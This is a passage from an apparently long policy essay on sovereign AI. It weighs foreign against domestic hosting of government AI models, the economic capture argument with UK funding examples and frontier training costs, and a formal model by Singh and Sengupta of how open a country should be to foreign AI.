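- **Disconnected clouds.** Local staff with security clearance run a standalone system, in some cases with no internet connection at all. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main customers. This gives the most protection against a remote shutdown, though the brief questions how disconnected some of these systems really are.

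Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, launched in January 2026, falls between the first two. Only staff who live in the EU operate it, and Amazon says it would keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. But Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so it offers narrower legal protection than a cloud run by an independent partner.

Nvidia and OpenAI sell different products as sovereign AI. Nvidia supplies complete AI data centres, usually for a national telecoms company to run. The brief found them in 25 countries. The operator is local, but moving to another chipmaker would mean rewriting a lot of code. OpenAI, which had 18 country programmes by June 2026, offers local hosting and adaptation to local needs, but customers cannot inspect or modify the underlying models. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence.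 A tax office might still find such a product worthwhile, provided it knows which entries in the table the purchase would change.

### Auditability, continuity and language

Besides secrecy, public services have reason to want control over the models they use so that they can review decisions. A taxpayer who appeals against a decision may ask how the office reached it. If a model helped, the office should be able to run the same version on the same file again, but the supplier of an online service may have altered or retired that version. With an open-weight model, the office can keep a fixed copy, test it on past cases and let an auditor repeat the tests. However, the office can't tell from the parameters alone why the model gave a particular answer or what it was trained on. Fully open models, whose developers also publish the training data and code, help with the question of what the model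 was trained on.

Continuity matters in public services because people can't switch to another provider to file their tax returns. The June 2026 shutdown is the obvious AI example, but other digital services have been disrupted too. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after Washington sanctioned him, Computer Weekly reports. Accidents can do as much damage as sanctions. Boget cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled 8.5 million computers in 2024. State systems also fail, so the teams behind Nubo and Pi, the interior ministry's cloud, are working to let applications move between them.

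The argument from language is that foreign companies have little reason to serve a small market well. Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest test of whether a public model can do better. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025 as a fully open model that emphasises support for many languages. The canton of Ticino's version translates confidential documents better than Llama Scout, a fair comparison because the canton could also have run Llama Scout privately. But Llama Scout was never among the strongest translators, so the result doesn't show that Ticino's version matches the best closed models.

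India has tried two approaches. The government platform Bhashini provides translation and speech tools in Indian languages, which other public services can build into their own systems. Sarvam, which the government chose to develop India's first home-grown foundation model, trains mainly on Indian data. The company promises voice assistants that understand a caller's dialect and process the recording on Indian servers under Indian law, but their accuracy still needs to be measured in each language.

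Fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model or making a deal with a foreign developer can bring many of the same benefits. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Iceland gave OpenAI high-quality Icelandic data in return for access and help preserving the language. The language argument supports national datasets and local adaptation more strongly than training from scratch. A deal like Iceland's can improve a foreign model's grammar, but the supplier can still drop the language later.

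### What domestic control costs

Weaker models can mean worse services. Blanc accepts that Nubo has fewer features than the American clouds, and domestic hosting doesn't help a citizen who gets a wrong answer about a benefit. But search, translation and summarising often don't need a frontier model, and an office can divide its work by sensitivity. The French tax administration occasionally uses American technology companies for public data such as aerial photographs, but keeps taxpayers' files on domestic systems. The case for domestic operation weakens where a task is both sensitive and too hard for the models the state can run.

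Local hosting can also be less secure. Amazon argues that a large cloud detects attacks no single customer could, and that spreading data across regions protects it. Its best example is Ukraine, where it helped move more than ten petabytes of data from 42 government authorities out of reach of missiles after the Russian invasion in February 2022. A strict localisation rule would have kept that data in danger. Amazon has an obvious interest in the argument, and ANSSI reports a growing number of attacks on clouds as well. Still, a small agency with few specialists would probably be safer in a large cloud than on its own servers. Shared government clouds such as Nubo, which France's culture ministry already uses for archiving, are a partial answer.

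The evidence on cost is mixed. Richard cites a Court of Auditors finding that SecNumCloud services cost 25 to 40% more than uncertified services from the same provider. The Senate's law committee therefore limited the bill to sensitive data and exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people. Boget, however, estimates that free software has saved the gendarmerie €534 million since 2004, though most of that saving is on ordinary computing and is weak evidence about the price of AI processors.

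Leaving a foreign supplier can also be expensive. France put its national health-data platform on Microsoft's cloud in 2019, when a French alternative would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to host it for two years. Six years later, the Sénat inquiry found that the promised move still looked distant and would cost far more than a sovereign solution would have at the start.

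Domestic control gives a government more power over its own citizens' data, an objection that more spending can't resolve. Most people have more to fear from the state that can tax, prosecute and detain them than from a foreign one. Richard reports that India's 2023 data-protection law requires organisations to give the state personal data, without the person's consent or knowledge, when the state needs it for a statutory function, national security or public order. That provision also applies to recordings that a voice assistant keeps under Indian law.

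Foreign hosting is a poor defence against this because foreign suppliers also obey local law. De Bilbao told the Assemblée nationale that Microsoft complies with the legislation of every country where it operates. A tax office holds its taxpayers' files in any case, but a model lets it search all of them at once. The logs of a public chatbot are also a new kind of record, showing what people asked about their debts, illnesses or immigration status.

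A government that hosts its own data can limit misuse by deleting logs quickly, keeping tax and police systems apart and requiring a warrant for access between them. These rules need an enforcer outside the ministry that runs the servers, because a tax office's own computing department is unlikely to challenge an improper order in court, as an American cloud company might.

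## Economic capture: the argument that buyers of AI lose the income from it

According to the economic capture argument, AI will shift income towards the companies that own models and compute, so a country that only buys AI will lose profits, tax revenue, skilled jobs and eventually whole firms. For example, a tax office that runs a downloaded model on its own servers keeps its files private, but the country earns little because it bought the processors abroad and the people who trained the model also live and pay taxes abroad. Proponents argue that state support can create domestic owners who will bring in more than the support costs.

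There is some evidence for the first half of this argument, but the claim that support will create such owners and repay its cost is mostly a forecast.

### What a country loses by only buying

The best evidence that AI enriches its owners comes from the chip industry. According to the UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), the AI chip industry is growing by an average of 30% a year, and Nvidia is the world's most valuable company. Owning a frontier model may also prove very profitable, but this is less certain. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, but Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier laboratories commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. According to a Google memo leaked in 2023, no laboratory had a "moat", or lasting protection from competitors, and free open-weight models have since added to the competitive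 pressure.

Profits and jobs don't always go to the same country. Google's shareholders own whatever DeepMind earns, but the laboratory employs people in London. Foreign companies also create jobs directly. In November 2025 the UK Government (2025) announced that seven AI companies would invest more than £350 million in Britain and create about a thousand jobs. A country that buys its AI can therefore collect wages and payroll taxes, but it gives up most of the profit and any say over where the company expands next.

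The evidence on lost firms is limited. ai@cam cites Tract, a British AI platform that closed after two years. Its founders blamed a home market that was "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". But start-ups fail in every country, so one closure is weak evidence about national policy. The British government complains that companies elsewhere too often commercialise British breakthroughs, but it does not estimate the lost income.

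The British government's slogan is to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Its science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, made the same case in a July 2026 letter to the AI minister, which the government published in October. They warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little power to shape the technology (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*). The council's definition of AI sovereignty includes capturing economic value, according to EconoTimes. But the council also asked ministers to decide where national capability matters and where dependence is acceptable, and to keep access to the leading foreign systems.

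President Macron's call for public buyers to favour European suppliers rests on similar reasoning. Public bodies in the EU buy so much that redirecting even a small share of their spending could give European AI companies a large market.

### Shares, compute and contracts

A state can gain from AI companies most directly by buying shares in them. Britain has a £500 million fund for this, called Sovereign AI. According to the fund's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), it invests up to £10 million in a young company, on market terms and alongside private investors. It also offers help that private investors can't match, including free public compute, a route to government contracts, and ten research visas that officials grant within one working day. If the company succeeds, taxpayers own part of it, and the early help may give it reasons to stay in Britain.

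The difficulty comes when the company grows. Fractile, a British designer of AI chips, raised £165 million in May 2026, which makes a £10 million stake look small. Founders who need that much often look abroad, and a minority shareholding would not normally let the state stop a sale. Ministers can block some takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but only on security grounds, not because Britain would lose the profits. For later growth, the state-owned British Business Bank is putting up to £150 million into a new hardware fund that an American investment firm, Playground Global, will run.

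Public compute lowers a company's costs instead. The Hardware Plan promises just over £1.1 billion of public and private money, of which £750 million is for a new supercomputer. Most of the rest is the £150 million for the hardware fund, £120 million for innovation and £80 million for skills. Researchers will be able to use the supercomputer for work they would otherwise pay a cloud company to run.

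The machine is also meant to create a market for British chips. The UK Government has set aside £400 million of its budget for specialised processors, although foreign companies may win some of that. The £400 million includes a £150 million advance market commitment, which is a promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a required standard. A start-up can show that promise to investors, and taxpayers pay nothing for chips that don't meet the standard.

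Much of the money spent on domestic AI will still leave the country. Woodward and Rogoyski put processors at roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model. At that ratio, a government that spent £100 million training a model at home would pay £50 million to £67 million to chip suppliers, nearly all of them foreign. British-designed chips would keep the designer's profit in Britain, but factories abroad would still make the most advanced ones.

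A government can also become a company's first large customer. ai@cam argues that when a hospital buys a British diagnostic tool, the developer gains revenue, a test under real conditions and a reference to show other buyers, which reduces the risk for investors. It also argues that a country can't "bank" AI capability for later, because models and the teams behind them improve through use. British public services tend to choose established foreign suppliers, which deepens the dependence that other public programmes are trying to reduce. ai@cam wants officials to consider, before they buy, whether a contract would build British capability. The Council for Science and Technology similarly proposes trials of British models in healthcare and national security, with time on national supercomputers.

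Favouring domestic suppliers has a price. Suppose a health service can buy a foreign system for £100 million or a British one for £120 million, and the British supplier spends half its income on foreign chips and cloud services. Choosing the British system keeps £60 million in Britain. But the supplier's engineers could have earned much of that in other jobs, so the real gain is smaller, while the extra £20 million is a definite cost. The choice is worthwhile only if the contract helps the supplier win later customers who are not obliged to favour it. The government seems to accept this, since it expects much of the value of its chip purchases to come from later sales to large data centres in Britain and around the world.

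Companies also need to believe that the state will still be buying in several years. On 20 July 2026, six weeks after the Hardware Plan came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham dismantled the department behind it and divided its work among other departments, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Burnham also gave the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet, so the commitments may well survive, but a start-up counting on them has reason to worry.

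### What the frontier costs

None of this British spending comes close to the cost of competing at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At those rates, a run that costs $300 million in 2026 would cost $720 million to about $1 billion in 2027, and $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion in 2028. Growth may slow as developers run short of power and capital, but a country that wants to keep up has to pay again for each new generation of models.

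The hardware costs more than any single training run. Drawing partly on a consultancy's figures, Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI processors at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. The entire Hardware Plan would pay for less than half of such a cluster. Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has about 550,000 processors.

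The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski still conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

Matching older models is much cheaper than matching the newest ones. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so after two years it takes about an eighth as much. A determined state can build last year's model, which is useful for security but a poor way to earn money, because customers can often download something as good for free.

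Woodward and Rogoyski suggest cheaper goals and give rough cost estimates. The table's last column is inferred from who would supply each part and is not in their estimates.

| Goal | Indicative cost | Income it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Run capable models on domestic infrastructure for government and critical services | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Contracts and jobs for local operators, while chip profits go abroad |
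| Adapt an open-weight model to a national language or a priority field | Under $10 million per model | Sales in markets that foreign companies neglect |
| Test models independently and train people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Skilled staff whom local firms can also hire |
| Gain legal control of data and the power to audit systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Better terms when companies want public data |
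| Train a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and $1–3 billion by late 2027 | A share of frontier profits, if there are any |

Woodward and Rogoyski chose the cheaper goals mainly for security, and none would bring a country much of the income at stake in the economic capture argument. Control of public data may be the most promising of these goals for income. ai@cam wants rules to stop foreign suppliers from profiting most from taxpayer-funded assets, such as National Health Service records. Such data is rare, and Britain could sell it without training a frontier model.

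### Whether using AI pays better than making it

A country that cannot afford to train frontier models might do better to concentrate on using AI well. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report, that for many countries wide use of AI will bring far greater returns than competing to train the best models. In their view, applications create the economic value, and a country falls behind mainly by failing to use what is already available. They also see a place for domestic production, because countries with strong hospitals, banks or manufacturers can build applications for them that foreign competitors would struggle to copy.

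A rough calculation supports this view. In an economy of £3 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's, a 1% rise in output from wider use of AI would be worth £30 billion a year. The Sovereign AI fund would have to grow sixtyfold for its total value to match one year of that gain. The 1% is only an illustration, but when every firm uses a technology, small gains at each can add up to more than the profits of a few national champions.

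Oxford Economics' *The economics of sovereign AI* (2026) takes a similar position on Asia and the Pacific. The AI Adoption Initiative, which favours faster uptake, commissioned the work. Oxford Economics modelled both the direct cost of building domestic AI and the productivity that countries lose if sovereignty policies slow the spread of AI. It concluded that governments can pursue sovereignty without giving up the productivity gains from AI if they keep their markets open and apply strong checks. The sponsor's interest is a reason for caution, but the lost productivity is a real cost, and it is easy to overlook because it does not appear in a budget.

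Advocates of domestic production reply that buyers may not keep the gains. If several suppliers compete and free models are nearly as good, prices stay low and most of the £30 billion goes to the firms that use AI. But a supplier whose customers can't leave can raise its prices until it takes much of the benefit. ai@cam points out that small businesses tend to rely on a few platforms, so one price rise could hit thousands of them at once. The laboratories are also losing money, and may have to charge more if investors stop covering their losses. Customers who have built their work around one model would then have little choice but to pay.

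Song and colleagues accept part of this argument. They distinguish "maker dependence", in which a government negotiates joint development or technology transfer, from "taker dependence", in which it adopts a foreign system whole and can't modify or audit it. They warn that taker dependence can lock a country in, especially under long contracts. They want governments to insist on systems that work with one another and to pool national demand so that suppliers compete for it.

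The worry about lock-in is justified, but it shows only that a country needs an alternative to its foreign supplier, which doesn't have to be a frontier model of its own. If a ministry can move its work to an open-weight model on domestic servers, the cost and inconvenience of moving limit how much the supplier can charge. Domestic servers and software that lets customers switch therefore give a country a good deal of bargaining power for a small fraction of what a frontier model would cost. They give it much less for tasks that only the best closed models can do.

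### A model of how open to be

Most governments will mix buying and making, and Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a formal way to choose the mix. Both work at the consultancy Accenture but wrote in a personal capacity. In their model a government chooses how much to spend on four areas (data, compute, models and local norms) and how open to be to foreign AI. Openness, O, runs from 0 for a closed country to 1 for a fully connected one. It covers things like foreign cloud services, open models and joint research. The government maximises

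W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

where:

- **W** is national welfare.
- **S** is an index of sovereignty, which rises with spending on the four areas.
- **α** is the weight the government gives to sovereignty, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − α for the benefits of openness.
- **g** is the size of those benefits, and **k** sets how quickly they arrive and level off.
- **p** is the exposure to foreign suppliers that each unit of openness adds, and **λ** is how much the government minds it. Their product, λp, is the exposure cost.

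A small increase in openness adds (1 − α)gk/(1 + kO) to welfare through its benefits and takes away λp through exposure. The benefit shrinks as openness grows, while the cost stays the same, so the best level, O*, is where the two are equal:

(1 − α)gk/(1 + kO*) = λp

Multiplying both sides by (1 + kO*)/(λp) gives 1 + kO* = (1 − α)gk/(λp). Subtracting 1 and dividing by k then gives

O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

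If the result is below 0 the country should close itself off, and if it is above 1 it should open fully.

With illustrative values of α = 0.5, g = 1 and k = 4, the best level of openness is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 when the exposure cost is 1, and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 when it is 0.5. In this example, a government that halves the exposure cost should therefore depend on foreign AI three times as much. Singh and Sengupta suggest ways to lower that cost, such as exit clauses in contracts and domestic fallbacks for critical services. They also cite an assurance agreement between governments that accompanied Microsoft's investment in the Emirati company G42.

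Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation or full openness is rarely best, but their formula alone doesn't establish this. With the same illustrative values, full openness is best whenever the exposure cost is 0.4 or less, and isolation is best whenever it is 2 or more. Whether a real country falls between those limits depends on numbers that are hard to measure, especially the exposure cost. Singh and Sengupta also assume that exposure grows in a straight line, but a country might lose little from its first few foreign suppliers and a lot once its hospitals and banks all use the same one.

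The model has no separate terms for profits, jobs or tax revenue, so it can't be used to decide whether a country should make AI for the income. It does include the cost of public money. Singh and Sengupta cite a 1987 estimate that each rupee the Indian government raises costs the economy between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees, because taxes discourage useful activity. If something similar holds elsewhere, a state AI fund that only earns back its budget loses money for the country.

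The model's largest omission is any link between spending and openness. In practice, imported chips make spending on compute worth more, and a domestic fallback makes foreign suppliers less dangerous. A government that built a good fallback could sensibly buy more from abroad, but domestic spending doesn't change λp in the equations, so the recommended level of openness would stay the same.
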